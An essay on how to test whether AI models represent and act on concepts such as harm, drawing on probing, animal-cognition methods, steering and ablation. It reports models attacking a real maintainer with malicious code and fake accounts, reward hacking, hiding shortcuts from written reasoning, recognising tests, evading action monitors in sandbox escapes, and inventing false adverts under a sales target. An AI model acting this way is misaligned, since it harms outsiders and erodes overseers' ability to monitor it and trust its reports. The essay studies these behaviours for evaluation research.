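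Theory-of-mind tests for models have often used stories like this, and small changes to the stories have exposed shortcuts. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 answered the ordinary version correctly but still said Sam would believe the label when the bag was transparent. That result doesn't show how current models would do, and the altered story may also be in their training data. Testers could make a memorized answer less useful by inventing a material. The story could say that a cloth called velm looks solid but that anyone within arm's reach can see through it, and then put the popcorn in a velm bag.

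### What models represent about their users

Researchers have studied what models infer about a user's traits more than what they infer about the user's intent. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write conversations for imaginary users, then trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. The best probes were right at least 94 percent of the time on other generated conversations. Changing the activations also changed the model's answers. Its original answer offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its activations toward low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

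In conversations with 19 real people, the probes for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average after six turns. One man noticed that the probe classified him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the probe had apparently detected the model's mistaken inference about him. A probe for intent could do the same, so testers need to decide whether they are measuring what the user intends or what the model has inferred.

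Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on obvious cues transfer badly to natural conversations. The training prompts opened by revealing something about the user. The probes were scored by macro-F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. Across three models, scores fell from 0.98 or 0.99 to between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations, so the information was available to probes. The labels for those conversations came from the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, which may account for part of the drop.

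Holmov and colleagues also altered what the models had inferred, and report that changing the inferred intent can change whether a model refuses the same request. This is good evidence that something like inferred intent affects behaviour, but changing one attribute sometimes affected others. On Llama 3.1 8B, attempts to change one attribute succeeded 78 percent of the time and also changed the model's answers about other attributes 37 percent of the time. Some of the effect on refusals could therefore come from another attribute. Several of the attributes, such as trust in AI, describe the user in general rather than what she wants from a particular message.

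### The coin at the end of the level

A model can also learn a goal in training that its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the problem.

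The experiment is a transfer test for a goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so only a level that separates them can show which one the agent learned. The score also needs a baseline, since an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later version, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 56 percent.

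Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's wrong goal was to reach the wall, since the coin had always been beside one. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. A probe could mislead in the same way if it found a representation of the user's intent in one part of a model while another part determined the reply.

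More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also handle coins placed elsewhere in it.

A model may not learn the right goal even if 2 percent of its training levels distinguish that goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner still earns about 99 percent of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. In two of their three tasks, standard training failed until about 10 percent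 of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

They had more success with methods that choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − reward the agent gets

If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, a mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. Training on high-regret levels focuses on the cases that expose the mistake. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, these methods worked when only 1 percent of levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. They depend on finding or creating such levels and on rewarding the right behaviour in them. To apply them to a chatbot, someone would have to know what users wanted in the rare cases where the usual reading of their words is wrong.

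*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization involve very simple systems. In another of Langosco's tasks, an agent rewarded for opening chests learned to gather far more keys than it needed. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. This is a fair reason not to predict a language model's behaviour from that of a game-playing agent, but a model that can explain the intended goal may still pursue another one.

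Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar ran a version of the coin experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, compared with about 67 percent after training on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone was not enough to prevent it, since Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent.

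Some models worked out the correct number and then chose the wrong letter. Qwen2.5 3B did this on 19 percent of problems according to an automatic check of the numbers and 66 percent according to an AI judge, so the true rate is uncertain. After training on shuffled answers, the figures were 0 and 6 percent. The models that chose the wrong letter could evidently still do much of the mathematics. It is less clear whether they represented what the developers wanted, because nothing in their training indicated that the letter was irrelevant.

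Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After the biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B picked the harmful act 84 percent of the time when it was option A, but never when the same text was option B. Without the swapped version, the first result could have been mistaken for a change in the model's values.

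## Testing whether a represented value governs behaviour

A model could understand harm as well as a blackmailer does and be just as willing to cause it. A developer who claims that a model avoids harm needs evidence that its actions change when the harm changes and nothing else does. Avoiding harm should also sometimes require the model to give up something, such as success at its task. A chatbot gives up nothing by refusing a dangerous request if its training rewarded refusal.

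### Making the food unattractive

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or it may press from habit, because food has followed pressing so often that the lever itself now sets off the response. During training, both kinds of rat press in the same way. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them by changing how much the rats wanted the food, a method called outcome devaluation:

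1. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They received another kind free, whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill and put them off that food. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

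The experimenters withheld the food in the last step because a rat that tasted it again could learn that pressing now led to something nasty. Without tasting it again, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. The rats that had developed an aversion to the free food controlled for the effects of illness. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than these controls, so the value of the food governed at least some of their pressing.

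Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluing a food reward on rats' lever pressing depended on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as the controls. This continued pressing is informative only if the rats no longer wanted the food, so experimenters also check whether they will eat it.

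Long training does not always turn an action into a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training if they could perform two actions that earned different foods. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. An experimenter therefore has to run the devaluation test to find out whether an action is a habit, and cannot infer it from the amount of practice.

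### A devaluation test for a model

Suppose an AI assistant orders stock for a chain of pharmacies. It has learned from many past orders that form A brings inhalers and form B brings bandages, and that both sell well. Among its other messages, it then receives a safety bulletin that says the current inhalers damage the lungs but does not mention either form. The manager asks the assistant to spend the rest of the month's budget, and the tester does not tell it what these orders bring.

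A second bulletin, used in other runs, makes the inhalers worthless to the business without making them harmful. The two bulletins separate three explanations of the assistant's orders:

| Bulletin about the inhalers | Orders follow habit | Orders follow profit | Orders follow patients' safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | form A as usual | form A as usual | form A as usual |
| Harmful, but still selling | form A as usual | form A as usual | less of form A |
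| Safe, but no longer selling | form A as usual | less of form A | form A as usual |

The tester should also run both bulletins with bandages in place of inhalers, to check whether any bad news makes the assistant order less of everything. Asking the assistant whether a patient should use the inhalers serves the same purpose as offering the rat its pellets. If it recommends them, it has not taken in the bulletin, and the tester can learn nothing about its values from its orders. To look for an effect of overtraining, the tester could train copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 past orders.

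### An attack that continued after the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran something close to a devaluation test after one of its own evaluations went wrong. That evaluation, in July 2026, was a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had no connection with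 the exercise, to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A model that avoids harm could still attack someone it wrongly takes to be fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person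 and whether it was within the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It had evidently processed the new facts, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

This behaviour resembles that of an overtrained rat that keeps pressing for food it will not eat, but it is better explained by Mythos 5 pursuing the flag and taking account of prohibitions, while giving little weight to facts about harm to the maintainer. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An automatic habit should have been harder to interrupt. Devaluing the flag would help to test this explanation. If the summary said that somebody had already retrieved the flag and nobody needed it any more, a model pursuing only the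 flag should stop, and one acting from habit should continue.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would harm real people; the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly attacked despite their answers. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person may prompt a model to consider something it had not been considering, so its answer shows what it can work out, but not necessarily what it was considering during the task.

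Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The two zero scores support different claims. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles and so might attack if someone removed them.

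### Changing the activations

Mythos 5 could have gone ahead with the attack despite the harm for several reasons. It may not have represented the harm while it was working, although it did when asked. It may have represented the harm without this affecting its choice. Or the harm may have counted against the attack but been outweighed by other considerations. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, but researchers can also steer or ablate the model's activations.

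Both methods start with a direction v that seems to represent harm, scaled to a length of 1. If h is the model's list of activations at some point, then h·v is the amount of activation along that direction. Steering adds a chosen amount, α. Ablation removes whatever is there:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

With two activations, let h be (2, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8). The amount along v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the amount to 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces it to 0. The model continues its calculation from the altered numbers, and the researcher compares its behaviour with its behaviour without the change.

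Ablating the direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it. If a model that normally declines to attack does so once the harm direction is removed, its restraint depended at least partly on that direction. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere. Steering tests whether the direction can affect behaviour. A positive result is weaker evidence, because strong steering can produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use.

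Suppose activation *a* is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later part of the model uses it. Activation *b* is 0 for every request, and the model would refuse if *b* rose above 1. A direction that gives equal weight to *a* and *b* separates the two kinds of request perfectly, because *b* never varies. Adding 3 units along this direction raises each activation by about 2.1, and the model starts refusing. The model never refuses without this intervention, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that it refuses because it represents harm.

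Two checks would expose the mistake. The first is to ablate the direction, which changes a harmful request's activations from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and the model answers as it did before. The second is to limit the push to the natural difference between harmful and harmless requests, about 1.4 units. That raises *b* only to 1, too little for a refusal. If the threshold for refusing were 0.5, though, even a push of this size would mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described illusions of this kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and showed that they can also arise when researchers copy part of one run's activations into another. Researchers should therefore use ablation alongside steering and compare both with the effects of random directions.

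These methods could help to explain an attack like the one by Mythos 5. Each possible reason predicts a different combination of results:

| Why the model attacks | Harm direction during the attack | After a moderate push along it | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm does not register during the task | low | attacks less | no change |
| Harm registers but has no effect | high | no change | no change |
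| Harm counts but is outweighed | high | attacks less | attacks more readily |

Researchers would have to run the experiment during the task. Steering along truth directions has changed answers only slightly or made them nonsensical. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction that affected refusals in conversation, but this does not establish that it affects a model hundreds of steps into a hacking exercise.

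### Stated values across wording, order and stakes

It is much cheaper to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They drew pairs from a set of 500 possible outcomes, asked models which of the two they preferred, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a formula that gives every outcome x an average value μ and a variance σ²:

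P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models showed cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 percent of the time, whereas a model that chose at random would show them in a quarter of all triples. When asked open questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

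Coherence is weaker evidence of a value than it seems, because a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would also never show cyclic preferences. Averaging a model's choices across both orders of presentation can also hide instability. If a model picks x 90 percent of the time when x comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the average of 65 percent looks like a mild preference for x, even though changing the order shifted the rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers should report that gap as well as the average.

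Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged this kind of research in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), focusing mainly on claims that a model holds the values of a particular culture. They found that models' answers changed substantially with the format of the question, and that agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others. They also repeated the comparison of lives with an added option for treating both outcomes as equal. GPT-4o mostly chose that option, so the earlier ranking depended heavily on forcing the model to choose.

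The two results are compatible. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference or create one, and a model may answer "equal" because raters approved of that answer. A better test would offer a choice between saving five Japanese lives and saving six American ones. A model that values the lives equally should save the six, while a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save the five. Because the numbers differ, a neutral answer would fit neither model. The choice should stay the same when the numbers are 500 and 600. If it changes, or depends on whether the question mentions "saving" or "not losing" lives, the exchange rate describes the model's answers to one questionnaire rather than a stable value.

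GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well answer more consistently. But even perfectly consistent answers would be about hypothetical choices, and a model may not act the way it answers. Mythos 5, for example, gave the right answer about the maintainer but attacked anyway.

### Models that recognise a test

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why later Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they realised they were being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would act as intended) in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models did this much more often.

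By December 2026, the newest model usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases.

A likelihood ratio gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose that a model that avoids harm behaves well in every run. Another model gives harm no weight, but it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and, by luck or for lack of opportunity, in 40 percent of other runs. The value of one run without an attack then depends on how often the second model recognises the test:

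| Tests recognised | Runs without an attack by the model that ignores harm | Likelihood ratio for avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 96% | 98% | 1.02 |

In the last row, good behaviour is almost worthless as evidence. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it is not, or may decide that it is and behave no differently. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. The company did use tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scored the results. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of audits, the judge linked awareness of the test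 to a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Testers could measure the effect of a model's suspicion by running the same scenario with and without the signs that it is a test. As in the Clever Hans tests, only the cue should change. If the attack rate stays at zero when suspicion falls from 96 percent to 10 percent, the good behaviour probably does not depend on suspicion. But realistic scenarios are hard to build. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

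Astra's attacks are harder to interpret for the same reason, since it may have thought that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting attacks as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings a simulation. That is a sensible policy for a safety tester, because a model that attacks whenever it believes its target is imaginary is dangerous if it forms that belief too easily. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was genuine.

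### Written reasoning as testimony

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on this reasoning and that it is unclear how to verify it, but they could not have understood the incident without it.

When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, they counted 15 kinds of invalid argument in the replies. In 90 percent of its replies, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Careless mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training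 rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

A monitor that reads such reasoning may find a model that seems to care about harm and has checked that there is none. It may also find no explicit thought about harm to real people or systems, since only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks contained any, depending on the model.

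Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Google, whose safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model is the subject of Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, found this in a small training run that it did not use for any released model. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts, which earn reward without doing the task properly, and how often its reasoning mentioned them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

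| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about such shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest in its work. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them. Similarly, a developer who trains a model not to write about hurting people may get a model that hurts people without writing about it.

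Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results do not show how often models do it unprompted. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

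Watching only a model's actions has limits too. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, a monitor checked the actions of Mythos 5.2 but not its reasoning. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, or about 16 percent of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent of their attempts. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

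Written reasoning is better evidence that a value does not govern a model's behaviour than that it does. If a model writes that its target is a real person and then attacks, the transcript records that it identified the target as a person and chose to attack anyway, and the model has little reason to invent either. A statement that it would never hurt anyone is weaker evidence, because it could come from a model that avoids harm or from one that has learned to write what testers approve of.

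## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests supports a much weaker claim than "the model understands harm." Researchers need sentences that claim no more than their results support. The scale below gives one for each of six grades of evidence, with harm as the example. It borrows from comparative psychology and AI research, including Katz and Wright's standard of full transfer and a milder version of Penn and colleagues' demand for further inferences. It is not an agreed standard, and others might reasonably divide or order the grades differently.

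| Grade | Evidence required | Sentence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separates known examples | A high score on other examples from the training collection | "The probe separates harmful from harmless requests in this collection." |
| 2. Transfers to new ones | A score on unfamiliar kinds of example close to the baseline | "It does so about as well on topics absent from its training." |
| 3. Survives tests on which named rivals disagree | Success where each likely cue and the concept give different answers | "The model represents harm, and not just alarming words, topic or its own refusals." |
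| 4. Serves across tasks and formats | Success in other formats, and in a task where the model must infer something from the concept | "The model can use its representation of harm in several tasks." |
| 5. Is used by the model | Removing the representation changes behaviour more than removing random directions does | "The model's refusals depend partly on its representation of harm." |
| 6. Governs choices at a cost | Choices change when only the harm changes, even if avoiding harm costs the model something | "In the situations tested, the model avoids harm even at the expense of its task." |

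Saying that a model "represents" harm requires evidence from its activations. Researchers who have only observed the model's behaviour should write that it "responds to" harm. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Under that standard, if a pattern in the activations predicts refusal, researchers may write that refusal is decodable from those activations, but not that the model represents it there. If changing the pattern changes refusals, they may report that effect for the conditions tested, but may not claim to have found the refusal mechanism.

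A model can meet a later grade without meeting all the earlier ones. Adams and Dickinson, for example, showed that their rats' lever pressing depended on the value of the food without examining the rats' brains. But any claim about harm needs tests of rival explanations. Otherwise, a model that gives up its task whenever it encounters the word "poison" could appear to be avoiding harm when it is only avoiding the word.

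### An invented case

A used-car website has a language model assistant that reads each car's records, helps sellers write adverts and warns them about misleading ones. The company wants to tell a regulator that the assistant "understands when an advert is misleading and avoids misleading buyers". It counts an advert as misleading if an ordinary buyer would believe something false about the car after reading it. Its testers keep only adverts for which three people independently agree on whether the advert is misleading.

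The testers train a probe on the assistant's activations, recorded after it has read a car's records and an advert. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on 200 other adverts from the same collection, half of them misleading. A word-only baseline reaches 0.86, so wording could account for much of the probe's score. The company can say, "A probe separates misleading from honest adverts in our collection."

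The company next tests the probe on 200 adverts for boats and cameras, by different writers. The AUROC is 0.95, and with tests this small, the 0.02 difference from the earlier result could easily be chance. The company can add that the probe "does about as well on boats and cameras, which were absent from its training".

The testers then list three things the probe might be detecting instead, and write a test for each:

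| Rival | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Glowing language | The same advert appears with records that make it honest and records that make it misleading | 0.91 |
| Glowing language plus a poor record | Adverts say "petrol" or "diesel", and so do the records, in all four combinations | 0.88 |
| False statements | Every statement is true, but half of the adverts mislead | 0.61 |

The second test is needed because a probe could pass the first by adding points for a glowing advert and points for a poor record. In the second test, which uses petrol and diesel, each advert and each record appears equally often in honest and misleading cases, so adding points gives an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, a probe needs information about whether the advert matches the record, as in a same/different task.

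The third test includes adverts that are true but misleading, such as one saying that a car "only went out on Sundays" when its owner raced it every Sunday. The probe does little better than chance on such adverts. The company therefore has to narrow its claim to "The assistant represents whether an advert contradicts the records." It has no evidence that the assistant represents the wider concept, though the assistant may do so in a way that this probe misses.

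The testers also try the probe on two other formats. It reaches 0.90 on messages between buyers and sellers and 0.66 on spreadsheet records. They then give the assistant a new task, in which each advert misdescribes one of five parts of a car and the assistant has to say which part a buyer should inspect first. It picks the misdescribed part in 84 of 100 cases, compared with 88 for people and 20 for guessing. These results are enough to support the claim "In ordinary text, the assistant can use a contradiction between an advert and the records in more than one task."

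The assistant normally warns sellers about 92 of 100 false adverts. When the testers remove the probe's direction from its activations, it warns about only 55. It still warns about missing photographs as often as before, so the removal has not stopped it from giving warnings in general. Removing any of 20 random directions instead leaves at least 88 warnings about false adverts. The company can say, "Its warnings about false adverts depend partly on this representation." "Partly" is necessary because more than half of the warnings remain after the probe's direction is removed.

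Finally, the testers ask the assistant to write adverts for 100 cars that have been in a crash. It denies the crash in 3 adverts when it has no sales target, and in 41 when it has a target that honest adverts would probably miss. When the target is the same but the cars are cheap enough to sell with honest adverts, it denies the crash in 4, so having a target is not enough to cause the false claims. The company cannot say that the assistant avoids false claims when honesty would probably make it miss a target.

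The strongest statement that all these results allow is:

"In ordinary text, our assistant represents whether an advert contradicts the records, and its warnings depend partly on that representation. We have no good evidence that it recognises adverts that mislead with true statements. When honesty threatened its sales target, it made false claims in 41 of 100 adverts."

### What to report

If the testers had not considered false statements as a rival explanation, the company would have had an AUROC of 0.95 on new products and no reason to doubt its wider claim. A report should therefore list the rival explanations that the researchers considered, including any they did not test, so that readers can look for any that are missing.

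A claim should also describe the controls exactly, because a control can introduce a new cue. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, give an example from research on whether monkeys can judge the number of shapes in a display. More shapes usually cover more area, so the experimenters kept the total area constant. But this made the shapes smaller in displays that had more of them, so a monkey could have used size instead of number. The experimenters eventually used seven sets of displays, each meant to block a different way of succeeding without judging number.

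Transfer scores should be reported with the baseline and the number of test items. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) recommends that researchers also publish their materials and settings, and the date of the test if a company can update the model without notice.

Failures deserve as much detail as successes. The company should report its results on true statements and on spreadsheets separately, with examples.

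### Where published proposals agree and differ

Several researchers have proposed rules for judging claims about AI cognition, and they agree most closely on testing rival explanations. Melanie Mitchell lists this as one of six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. She calls it perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. The other five are to watch for one's own tendency to see human traits in machines, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and analyse failures.

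Ivanova shows how high scores can mislead without such tests. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Its designers thought that answering required knowledge of the world, and by 2020 language models were over 90 percent correct. But when researchers deleted the first half of each sentence, which should have made the question unanswerable, models still beat chance. They could evidently get some of the answers from word associations.

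Rane and colleagues apply five similar principles to transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". They tested GPT-4o, now an old model, and Rane and colleagues report these scores in a draft of the paper:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three items, A to C | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
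| Animals in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Words whose order the model had to learn from feedback | 40% (roughly chance) |

In the last task, GPT-4o chose between neighbouring words in a hidden order of seven and was told whether each choice was correct. It then chose between words it had not seen together, such as the second and the sixth. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. That is fair if "general" means across tasks and formats. But the model was never told that one word was greater than another, so it may have treated the task as memorising six separate pairs. A safer sentence would be "GPT-4o makes transitive inferences from stated comparisons, though less reliably when those comparisons contradict real-world knowledge."

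Researchers differ in how much they worry about missing an ability that a system has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give equal attention to crediting a system with too much and with too little. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, worry mainly about claiming too much. They compare research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers had not measured how often such apt combinations would arise by chance.

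Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, use control conditions, define what they are testing and avoid describing behaviour in mental terms without good reason. In one of their examples, a model underperformed after being told to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. This shows that the model can underperform, but it may only have been following instructions. When a model wavers between two goals in a sinister story, they suggest testing it, as a control, on the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If it wavers there too, the wavering is poor evidence of a wish to avoid being shut down.

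These proposals rely mostly on behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead, because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. They set four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent answers when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with another.
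- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as a belief, in deciding what to write.

Their requirements overlap with every grade on the scale except the last, which concerns values rather than beliefs. They also explain why accuracy is not enough. In their earlier test with negations, for example, probes' scores on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as "this is true".

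Rane and colleagues also suggest a way to describe behaviour whose cause is unknown. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey, which helps the pups learn to hunt. Researchers can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups know. They could likewise say that a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs has a "functional theory of mind". The label doesn't assume a particular mechanism, but it could cover anything from passing one familiar test to succeeding at 20 different tasks, so the claim should also name the tests.

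Researchers also disagree about how much the stakes should matter. Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. Jonathan Birch seems to take the opposite view on animal welfare, proposing that standards of evidence depend on the moral consequences of error. The two positions are compatible if the stakes affect what people do but not how they describe the evidence. A regulator may have good reason to order more checks because of one alarming transcript, but should still describe the evidence as a single transcript.

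### Detectors that only have to work

Someone could object that a detector only needs to work where people use it, whatever it tracks. A smoke alarm is worth buying even though it responds to particles in the air and has no concept of fire.

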